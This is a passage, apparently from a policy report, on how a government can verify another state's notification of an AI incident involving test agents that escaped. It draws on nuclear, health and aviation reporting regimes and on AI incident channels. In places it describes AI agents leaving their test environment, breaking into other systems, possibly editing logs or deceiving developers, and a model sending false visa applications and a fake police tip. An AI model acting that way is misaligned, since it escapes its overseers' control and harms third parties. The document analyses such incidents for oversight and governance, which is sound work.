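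One of the two scales that intelligence agencies use is for likelihood. ODNI's version has seven steps, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). On this scale, State B's belief that the agents reached no other system rises from "roughly even chance" to "likely" (55 to 80%) after the weaker search. Readers can't tell from the word "likely" how much of that belief came from the search, because an official who trusted State A enough to start at 71% and checked nothing would use the same word.

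The other scale measures confidence, which is how good the basis for a judgment is. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. State B would therefore write: "It is likely that the agents reached no other system. We have low confidence in this judgment because ten operators did not answer."

The reason in the second sentence is more useful than the word "low". In a paper that the US government released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University examined how agencies use confidence levels. They found that most agencies agreed on three levels, high, moderate and low, but not on the criteria for each. All the agencies emphasised the quality of sources most, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate"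 by default. The flawed 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes also contained unexplained confidence levels.

### The danger of false reassurance

A critic might say that State B should never have agreed to partial checks. Suppose State B confirms only that the 10,000 records match their hash. State A can then announce that a foreign government has verified the developer's records, and a minister in State C who would have doubted the notification stops asking questions. The developer gains credibility for the whole report from a check on its least controversial claim. After the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI faced a similar complaint that it had set restrictive terms and then taken credit for independent scrutiny.

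The danger is greatest when the reporter chooses the check. A developer that knows about a visit to a hospital can offer a search that would miss that hospital. The search then has a catch rate of zero, so a clean result should leave the probability of State B at 50%, however thorough the search looks.

But if State B refuses every partial check, it has only State A's word. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at their lowest level would not count as an audit by some standards in other fields, but they still consider it meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. A partial check can also reveal its own gaps, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, and lead to fuller access.

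The reply is convincing for any check that could have contradicted the report. Before agreeing to a check, State B should ask what result would contradict the report. If no result would, State B should not describe the check as verifying the report.

State B can reduce the remaining danger by publishing the scope of its work along with the result. Wijk and colleagues did this even in a short public summary of the Hugging Face investigation, and their full report included a statement about OpenAI's redactions. State B could also agree with State A in advance that anyone who cites the check will quote the short finding in full.

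State B should also report every refusal. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditors did not examine and why, including any denial of access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want auditors to draw an *adverse inference*, which means counting the refusal against the company.

How much a refusal should count depends on how often reporters with nothing to hide would also refuse. If 80% of reporters with something to hide would refuse and 60% of the others would too, a refusal lowers State B's belief that State A is hiding nothing from 50% to 43%. If secrecy law forces State A to refuse whether or not it is hiding something, the refusal is no evidence of a hidden visit, but State B should still list it because it limits what the check could find.

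Findings should also have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks because the company keeps changing its systems. They recommend stating the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdrawing it when those conditions change. A finding that the repaired proxy now keeps agents contained should therefore lapse when the developer changes the proxy's settings or tests a new model.

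New evidence about what happened in March may emerge. State B could set a date in September to review its finding on other systems, or do so sooner if any of the ten silent operators replies. ODNI expects analysts to explain how a new judgment differs from the previous one and what led to the change. If one of the ten operators finds a connection in August, State B should publish the new result alongside the old one, so that anyone who relied on "no connection found" can see what changed.

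## How nuclear, health and aviation regimes handle reports they cannot fully check

State B's officials must now decide what to do with several bounded findings and no proof. Governments have faced the same problem for decades after nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and plane crashes. In each field, international rules set out who must report and what the recipient may ask and see.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Under it, they notify each other of accidents directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The World Health Organization (WHO) receives reports of outbreaks under the International Health Regulations. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), covers aircraft accidents.

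| | Nuclear accident | Disease outbreak | Aircraft accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The state responsible for the facility | The state where the event occurs | Usually the state where the accident happened |
| Deadline | At once | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | With a minimum of delay |
| First report | Nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location | The event and any health measures taken | Aircraft, operator, time, position, casualties, dangerous goods and a description |
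| What the recipient may ask | More information, if it is an affected state | Whether reports from other sources are correct | Documents, witness information and a part in the tests |
| Access to the site | None | Only if the state accepts WHO's offer | Yes, for states with a defined link to the aircraft |
| After a refusal | Negotiation, then arbitration or a court | WHO should tell other states, if the risk is great enough | Other states may work with the information they have |

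### Nuclear accidents

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, Centre for International Law copy) requires the reporting state to follow its first message promptly with whatever information it has on eight subjects. These include the facility, the cause, the quantity and height of the release, the weather and the monitoring results.

Most of these items help a neighbouring state work out where the radioactive material will go and whom to protect. Its government can start with the quantity released, the height of the release and the wind, without knowing the cause. The reporting state may give an "assumed or established cause", but it does not have to say which it is.

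An affected state can ask for more information, and the reporting state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". No article lets anyone else inspect the site. Unless one of them has opted out, either side can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only after negotiations have failed for a year, which is far too long in an emergency.

The Convention offers some help with detection. If a member state has no nuclear activities but its neighbour runs a nuclear programme and has not joined, the member state can ask the IAEA to study a monitoring system for it. Such a system would give the member state a record that the neighbour doesn't control.

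### Ruthenium-106 in autumn 2017

In September and October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. No government had reported an accident. At first, nobody knew where the source was or how much it had released (Saunier, Didier and colleagues, 2019, *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*). The IAEA's incident centre formally asked European monitoring networks for their measurements (Jakab, Ádámné Sió and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*).

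The readings were not directly comparable, because stations collect particles on filters for different lengths of time. If a filter runs for seven days and the cloud passes in one, its reading will be a seventh of the true concentration. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues corrected for this in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019) by estimating how long the cloud had stayed at each place. They had more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. The highest concentrations exceeded 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or about one radioactive decay every seven seconds. These levels were harmless, but their spread over such a wide area suggested a large release.

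The filters held ruthenium and almost no other radioactive substances, which suggested that the cloud came from a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, where workers separate these substances chemically. A damaged reactor would normally release many of them together.

The filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 therefore falls about 100,000-fold in two years. Masson and colleagues estimated that the ruthenium was about two years old and was released at an advanced stage of reprocessing. They suggested that the plant may have been making a large source of cerium-144 for a physics experiment.

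Saunier and colleagues used *inverse modelling* to locate the release. For each candidate location, a computer model calculated how the recorded winds would have carried a release from there to each station. It then adjusted how much was released and when, until the calculated concentrations matched the measured ones as closely as possible. The researchers compared how well each location fit the measurements, and quickly identified the southern Urals, in Russia, as the most likely origin.

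In a later talk, Saunier (2021) reported that changing the weather data, the assumptions about how particles settle or the measure of fit hardly changed the estimated location of the source. But the estimated size of the release varied almost sevenfold across 16 combinations of these choices. With a measure that compares ratios, the eight results ranged from 146 to 309 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second). With a measure that compares absolute differences, which gives the highest readings more weight, they ranged from 488 to 993. All 16 estimates assumed that the release came from Mayak, a large nuclear complex and the only nuclear facility in the region.

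Russian authorities repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved in the 2017 ruthenium release, according to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020). In December 2017, officials suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere, Inverse reported. Masson and colleagues rejected both this explanation and the possibility of a source in Romania. The 2020 study then found that the proportions of ruthenium isotopes were consistent with civilian nuclear fuel. The environmental group Bellona adds that Russia's own weather service had also found ruthenium in the region, which, if true, weakened the denial.

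A careful recipient could say the evidence supports the release and, less firmly, an origin in the southern Urals. Mayak is a strong inference from the map and the chemistry. The cerium explanation is only a suggestion, because no outsider has published an examination of the plant's filters or operating logs. World Nuclear News mentions an earlier finding that there was not enough information to tie the emission to any of the suspected activities. No country has declared the release, and in 2025 Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues were still tracing its source in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, this time from ruthenium that had settled on the ground.

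The Convention may not have required a country to report the release. Its duty to notify covers releases that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and the levels measured abroad were harmless. A government could admit the accident and still argue that the Convention did not apply.

The lack of an admission made little practical difference to most of Europe, because each country could measure its own air and see that nobody needed protection. It mattered more to people near the source. Bellona reports that Steinhauser and his colleagues could not fully assess the effects close to Mayak, and that he saw a risk of harmful doses for anyone directly in the cloud.

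### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations use *verification* in an unusual sense. In the current text, included in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), it means that a state itself tells WHO what is happening on its territory. A state can therefore verify an outbreak by describing it again, which State B would record as a second claim by the same reporter.

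The Regulations partly make up for this weakness by letting WHO start from a report by almost anyone. It may use news articles, doctors' messages or another government's information if it assesses them by normal epidemiological methods, but it must consult the state concerned before acting on them. Within 24 hours, the state must reply to or acknowledge the request and send the information it has. Other states must report too. If a traveller arrives with a dangerous infection, the country of arrival must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving the evidence.

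WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about cases of viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. Its media monitoring also picked up a report of the cases on ProMED, a disease-alert service. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

Outside evidence then exposed a larger problem with the official count. By the middle of January Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases, while Thailand and Japan had found three among travellers from the city. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London used those three to estimate the total. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people, and about 3,300 passengers a day flew abroad from it. If roughly ten days passed between infection and detection, the chance that an infected person flew abroad in that time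 was

3,300 × 10 / 19,000,000 ≈ 0.00174

Three cases abroad therefore implied about 3 / 0.00174, or roughly 1,700, in Wuhan. The plausible range was wide because there were so few cases, from about 400 to 4,500, but even the lower figure was ten times the official count. The calculation assumed that infected people travelled as often as everyone else. It did not show that anyone in Wuhan had hidden cases, since limited testing could also explain the low official count.

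Even after the latest amendments, WHO has no right to enter a state to assess an outbreak. It has to offer help, which can include an on-site assessment, and the state can decline. If the state declines and the risk is great enough, WHO "should" now share its information with other states, while taking the state's views into account. Before the amendments, the wording was "may". The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025 and for four others a year later, except where a state rejected them.

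WHO can declare an international emergency without the affected state's agreement. If its Director-General and the state still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General consults an emergency committee and weighs its advice alongside the state's information and other scientific evidence. Any resulting recommendations are non-binding and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, so a mistake made on incomplete evidence is easier to correct than a finding of guilt would be.

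Even when a state reports an event, WHO generally does not share the notification with other states until the event meets certain conditions, such as confirmed international spread. This protects a state that reports early from an immediate reaction by its trading partners, but those partners may have to wait for information that could help them check the report.

### Aircraft accidents

Aviation investigators can often examine the physical evidence directly. Under Annex 13, the state where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and its investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send an *accredited representative*. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020, since replaced by a 2024 edition) gives these representatives the right to visit the scene, examine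 the wreckage, receive documents, take part in reading the flight recorders and join discussions about causes.

A state whose citizens died has fewer rights. Its expert can visit the scene and receive the final report, but before publication the expert learns only about the investigation's progress and the facts approved for release. Representatives with full access must keep what they learn confidential unless the lead state consents, so their states give up much of their freedom to publish.

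The lead state sends the other participating states a draft of its final report before publishing it. If they comment within 60 days, the lead state must include the substance of their comments in the report or, if they prefer, append the comments. Readers can then see what the states could not agree on.

In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia led the investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the aircraft was made in the United States. Both countries' investigators concluded that a false sensor reading had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. They disagreed about why the sensor failed and how far the crew's actions contributed.

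Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault. The NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, and that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. The agency published its comments on its own website because, it said, the Ethiopian report linked only to an outdated version of them.

Both sides had something at stake, since Ethiopia's government owned the airline, while American companies had produced the aircraft and American regulators had approved it. Full access did not remove those interests, but it narrowed the dispute to particular parts of the explanation, because both sides could see from the flight-recorder data that the software had pushed the nose down. In the ruthenium case, outsiders could not even get the suspected operator to accept that a release had happened.

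This access is not guaranteed. If the state where the aircraft crashed does not investigate, another state with a link to the aircraft can ask to take over. If it gets no answer within 30 days, it should go ahead with whatever information it has. This does not apply if the request is explicitly refused, so a government is in a stronger position if it refuses than if it does not reply. A state that goes ahead may still not get access to the wreckage.

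Investigators are supposed to publish within 12 months if possible. The law firm DAC Beachcroft writes that criminal proceedings are the most common reason for delay, and that accidents involving national security account for a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report. Conflicts of interest are another cause, for example when a government investigates a crash in which its own agencies played a part.

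In March 2026 ICAO adopted changes that address these problems, after suspicions of hostile acts had raised doubts about several investigations. A state with a conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another state or invite outside observers, but it does not have to do either. The changes also clarify that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. They do not apply until November 2028.

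### Acting before anyone has proved the cause

In all three fields, the first report goes out before it is complete. Annex 13 expressly forbids delaying a report for lack of information, and the nuclear Convention requires only the data available at the time. An incomplete report is still useful because many protective measures need only one or two reliable facts. A health ministry can test arriving passengers while the origin of a disease is still unknown, and a neighbouring country can measure radiation in its air without waiting for the operator's explanation.

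Agreed thresholds reduce arguments about when a state must report. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. It does not first have to establish how the patient caught the disease or predict how many others will fall ill. For less obvious events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it risks spreading internationally, and whether it risks prompting trade restrictions. They notify WHO if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes.

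*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the smallpox rule to AI. Its framework would escalate an incident at once if an AI system had helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if model weights had leaked, or if the developer had lost control. In the constructed notification, State A's statement that the agents left their test environment would probably meet the last condition. State B could then alert its hospitals the same day, before settling whether there were forty agents or forty-four.

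In a paper exercise, Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents. It led them to escalate five, issue a lower-level alert for two and discard three, including an alleged plot to use ricin. The exercise is too small to measure how often the framework would err, but it exposed a practical weakness, because a threshold cannot work if nobody holds the data it requires.

For example, a developer might detect that its model weights were stolen but have no way to see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 counts such a leak as a reportable incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A rule that made the leak itself reportable would rely on evidence the developer can have. State B would still depend on the developer to notice the leak and report it honestly.

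### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Everyone who measured the ruthenium cloud used the becquerel, so readings from Hungary and Norway could go into the same calculation even though the stations' filters ran for different periods. AI investigators have no shared unit. Even "reached" has no agreed meaning, so adding two companies' counts could produce a meaningless total.

Aviation solved part of this problem by fitting aircraft with recorders before any accident occurred. Investigators from several countries can read the same device and know which aircraft carried it. AI developers have no shared equivalent, and agreeing on one after an incident would not recover evidence that nobody captured.

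Physical traces also have a known relation to their source. Physicists know how fast ruthenium decays, and meteorologists record the winds. Airlines knew how many passengers left Wuhan, so three infected travellers could support a rough estimate of 1,700 cases. State B cannot make a similar estimate from the three systems the agents reached on its territory. It does not know what fraction of the agents' targets were there, so the total could be three or three hundred.

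The agents may also have chosen targets that keep poor logs, or edited the logs they found, whereas a radioactive cloud cannot change the reading on a filter. Even good outside records of an AI incident may therefore be a biased sample of what happened, and collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the bias.

Annex 13 is even harder to transfer, because it relies on the accident having a location. The wreckage and most of the evidence usually lie in one country, which has the authority to seize them. In the constructed case, the agents ran on computers in State A but broke into computers in State B. If State B counts as the place of the accident, it would lead the investigation without controlling the developer's logs. If State A counts as the place, it would lead an investigation into a company under its own supervision, and State B might have only the limited rights of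 a country with victims.

AI incidents also differ in who controls the evidence. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. Aircraft manufacturers also have trade secrets, but Annex 13 gives them a defined, subordinate role in an investigation. They can propose advisers, who work under their government's representative, and comment on the draft report. OpenAI had much more control than this over the scope and publication of the Hugging Face investigation.

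Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the leading AI powers would accept an enforceable agreement at present. They argue that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has little incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty. Full access on the aviation model is therefore unlikely, but Annex 13 also contains a more limited right. A state with a link to the aircraft can ask for the wreckage to be left undisturbed until its representative has inspected it, and the state holding the wreckage must comply as far as is reasonably practicable. The AI equivalent would be a right to have logs and model versions preserved on request, without anyone handing over a model, while the governments negotiate over who may examine them.

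## What a checked claim can do in AI incident channels

As far as is known, no AI incident channel that governments had announced by December 2026 gives another country the right to have logs preserved. The channels differ widely in what evidence a reporter must keep or show and in how much of it the recipient can test.

| Channel | Status in December 2026 | Evidence the reporter must keep or show | What the recipient can test |
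|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, with no public sign that it is open | None specified | Only what it can see for itself |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Demands immediate reports | None specified, though voluntary federal practices list logs, model weights and refused actions | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | Documentation of serious incidents and corrective measures | Documents and the model itself, if the Commission uses its powers |
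| EU, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The system, unaltered until the authorities know | Documents and data, and in some cases source code |
| California and New York | In force in California, and from 1 January 2027 in New York | A short description of the incident | Very little in the report itself |
| OECD reporting framework | Voluntary template | Answers to a common set of criteria | Nothing, since it only makes reports comparable |

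### The US–China channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the channel in Washington in September, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

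A few days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of an "incident line". In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he says the two sides still had to start discussing protocols and agree on the leading dangers. On 10 November he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

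A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents called for an alert or what should happen after one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). China's summary did not list the areas of work that Bessent had named.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said they both favoured minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

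Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Neither article mentions the incident channel. The public evidence supports the claim that the two leaders agreed to create a channel, but it does not establish whether anyone can send an alert through it.

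Each government would also have to learn about incidents from its own companies. A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, argues that the leading companies in both countries do not provide the information the channel would need. China divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical capacity, and many of its best experts work at private institutes that have no power to inspect a company's internal logs. A notification from either government could therefore be as secondhand as State A's.

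### The American demand for reports

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. A few days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the Force declared that AI companies had a national security duty to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It warned it would not tolerate late reports but named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News adds that the report of the demand did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance.

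The demand has little legal backing. According to a September explainer from CNA, AI developers had no broad federal duty to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Narrower rules cover some incidents. For example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors.

Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by 1 February 2027. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is designing the reporting process.

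Three federal agencies gave more detail about evidence in ten voluntary practices, published on 16 October, for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want companies to preserve model weights, intermediate versions, test environments, network logs, reasoning text, and any actions and tool calls that the system rejected. The logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and out of the agents' reach.

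Such logs would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The agencies also want the key facts checked by humans and by models from a different family than the one that misbehaved.

The National Law Review's list includes sharing timelines and transcripts with incident responders at affected organisations. If State A's developer followed this advice, the operators of the three systems could compare its records with their own without waiting for either government. The list does not include depositing a hash of the logs with an outsider, which State B would need most.

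The agencies also define a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. Hoefer points out that this counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies do not count hostile instructions hidden in a prompt as the primary cause, because they treat the resulting actions as instructed. To classify State A's incident, State B would therefore need to know that no outsider had instructed the agents, which it cannot check without seeing what the agents read.

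The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, probably could not check many reports. It had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). (Delo puts the budget at $15 million.) Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, and some critics fear that this could soften its findings. A foreign government that receives a US notification should ask whether CAISSI checked it or only passed on the company's account.

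### European and state laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. No US rule described above gives the recipient of a report powers this broad.

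However, the Commission does not have to use these powers. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation after such a report, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

In July, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the system, but the provider could still lose logs that expire on schedule.

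California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But according to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody was hurt in State A's incident, so it might not meet the threshold either, unless the agents deceived the developer to get around its controls.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Verification is still weak for incident reports, because none of the four items a report must include is evidence. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined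 the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, but it also covers only developers of frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, there might be no company to report it and no developer's log to check. Investigators would then have to rely on records from the infected machines and the networks between them.

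The OECD's framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident. It could give State A and State B a common form, but it doesn't require anyone to report or give the recipient access to evidence.

### Proposed channels and escalation rules

Before the September agreement, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, outlined a possible design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their channel would be voluntary and carry only factual, technical information about shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. Other mechanisms would deal with attribution and clearly adversarial incidents.

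Their best argument for a new channel is speed. The existing defence telephone link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. State A's developer stopped its agents within 36 hours, so the incident could have ended before the two governments spoke. Politics can also block a channel. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and after a Chinese and a US aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

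Elmgren and Koh's seven guiding principles do not include checking a notification, partly because they rule out enforceable commitments. They also define an incident narrowly, as an event that endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. State A could argue that forty agents it had already stopped did not qualify.

Another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would allow more checking. It recommends a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Participants would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. State B could use such a review to compare its logs with State A's, and having company representatives present would help, because companies hold most of the evidence. But none of these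 four functions would require anyone to keep records until the review.

The escalation rules by Gomez and colleagues help governments decide which incidents need an international response. One of the researchers works at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, and the others at Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce. Officials work through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
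2. Does another regime exclude it, as many do with military systems?
3. Does it meet one of the conditions for immediate escalation, such as loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

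The answers to the eight criteria lead to escalation, an alert or no international response. The first criterion allows for different levels of confidence that AI was a cause, but none of the eight covers who supplied the facts or whether anyone checked them. The reporter's wording can therefore decide the outcome. State A wrote that agents "left a test environment". If it had written instead that a test made some unauthorised connections, since closed, officials might have treated the same event as a near miss and issued only an alert.

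State B could use its own logs to correct such a description. The fourth criterion also gives State B a reason to ask other governments about small incidents that they would not report on their own. If State C finds a failed login attempt that used a password stolen from one of the three systems, that attempt could be part of the same incident.

### Five decisions about the constructed notification

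State B needs more certainty for some decisions than for others. Let C be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and L the cost of not acting on one that turns out to be true. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the claim is true is greater than

C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless search does an operator 1 unit of harm and an undiscovered intruder does 99. A search is then worthwhile if the chance that an intruder is present exceeds 1%. If State B started from even odds that the agents had reached a fourth system, the chance was still about 29% after 30 of the 40 operators searched and found nothing. Assume the agents made at most one such visit, with each of the 40 operators equally likely to be the target. The ten operators who never answered then account for about 18 of the 29 percentage points, or 1.8% each. The 30 who searched account for the other 11 points,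 or less than 0.4% each. State B should therefore send technicians to the ten who never answered, but a second search by the others would not be worthwhile.

Suppose that fining an innocent developer is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go. The threshold for a fine is then a 90% probability of guilt. The ratio is invented, but the threshold should be much higher for a penalty than for a warning, because an unjust penalty is hard to undo, while an unnecessary warning wastes a few hours.

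| Decision | What is enough | In the constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Warn operators | The unchecked notification | State B can warn its hospitals on the first day |
| Ask for more | An undetermined finding that names the missing record | The 144 unexplained machine-hours justify a request for launch records |
| Escalate internationally | A reported trigger, preferably with one supported fact that affects other countries | The owners of the three systems have logged 60 contacts |
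| Attribute responsibility | Supported findings about whose agents they were and, for some accusations, who instructed them | State A admits that the agents were the developer's, but nobody has checked their instructions |
| Impose penalties | A supported breach of a specific rule, after the accused has had a chance to answer | None so far |

When State B escalates, it should keep State A's claims separate from its own findings, so that State C does not mistake repetition for confirmation. State B can tell other governments that connections from the developer's network reached three of its systems, because the owners' logs support this. It still has only State A's account that the connections came from AI agents, and that there were forty of them.

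Attribution is harder because it combines several claims. State A's admission that the agents belonged to a developer on its territory is good evidence, since State A had little to gain from making it up. Its claim that a misconfigured proxy caused the incident is more convenient for State A, so it needs independent support. State B's rebuilt test cannot show whether anyone had told the agents to attack State B.

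How much State B must prove also depends on what it means by responsibility. Clayton argues that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and Bessent blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". By this standard, State B would only have to show that the agents belonged to the developer. To accuse State A's government of ordering the intrusion, State B would need evidence of the order, such as the agents' original instructions and proof of who wrote them.

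To impose a penalty, State B has to identify the rule the developer broke. Whether a report was late often depends on when the company discovered the incident. Of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered the false tip. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. If a rule counts time from discovery, only the last nine days count, and the regulator has to check the discovery date against the company's internal alerts and messages.

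If the law requires intent, a false statement is harder to punish than a late one. For example, a log from a fourth system could contradict State A's notification without showing that the developer knew about the visit. A failure to preserve records may be the easiest breach to prove. If the developer had promised to keep all 10,000 records and could not produce one that State B drew at random, State B could prove the breach without knowing anything about the agents. But the developer is in State A, so State A would probably have to impose any penalty.

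### Early notice or proof

Demanding proof can discourage the reports a channel needs. Hoefer explains that a candid report may include what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help others prevent future incidents, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The National Law Review already suggests that companies should, where appropriate, have a lawyer direct incident investigations to preserve legal protections. A regulator may never see documents that a company protects this way.

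Governments also have reason to be cautious because logs could show a rival how a developer's network is laid out and what its models can do. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China three days before the Shenzhen talks, and after the talks Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Given these tensions, either government could take a request for logs as attempted espionage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Elmgren and Koh say that waiting for mature domestic reporting systems may take too long.

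The case for proof is that a government can also use a notification to mislead. In the victim's logs, an intrusion by escaped agents can look the same as one by agents sent deliberately. A government that expects its attack to be discovered could report it as an accident, and the victim might delay its response for several days. Elmgren and Koh's design could unintentionally make this easier, because their channel is for shared risks and using it implies that the incident was not an attack. A government could also send a false notification to learn which systems the victim checks first and what its operators can detect.

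The opposite mistake is just as dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Proof therefore helps honest reporters too, because they may urgently need the other side to believe that their agents escaped by accident.

A staged procedure could meet most of these concerns:

1. **Notice within hours.** State A sends the information that operators need to protect themselves and marks each item as known, estimated or unknown. It does not have to prove any of it.
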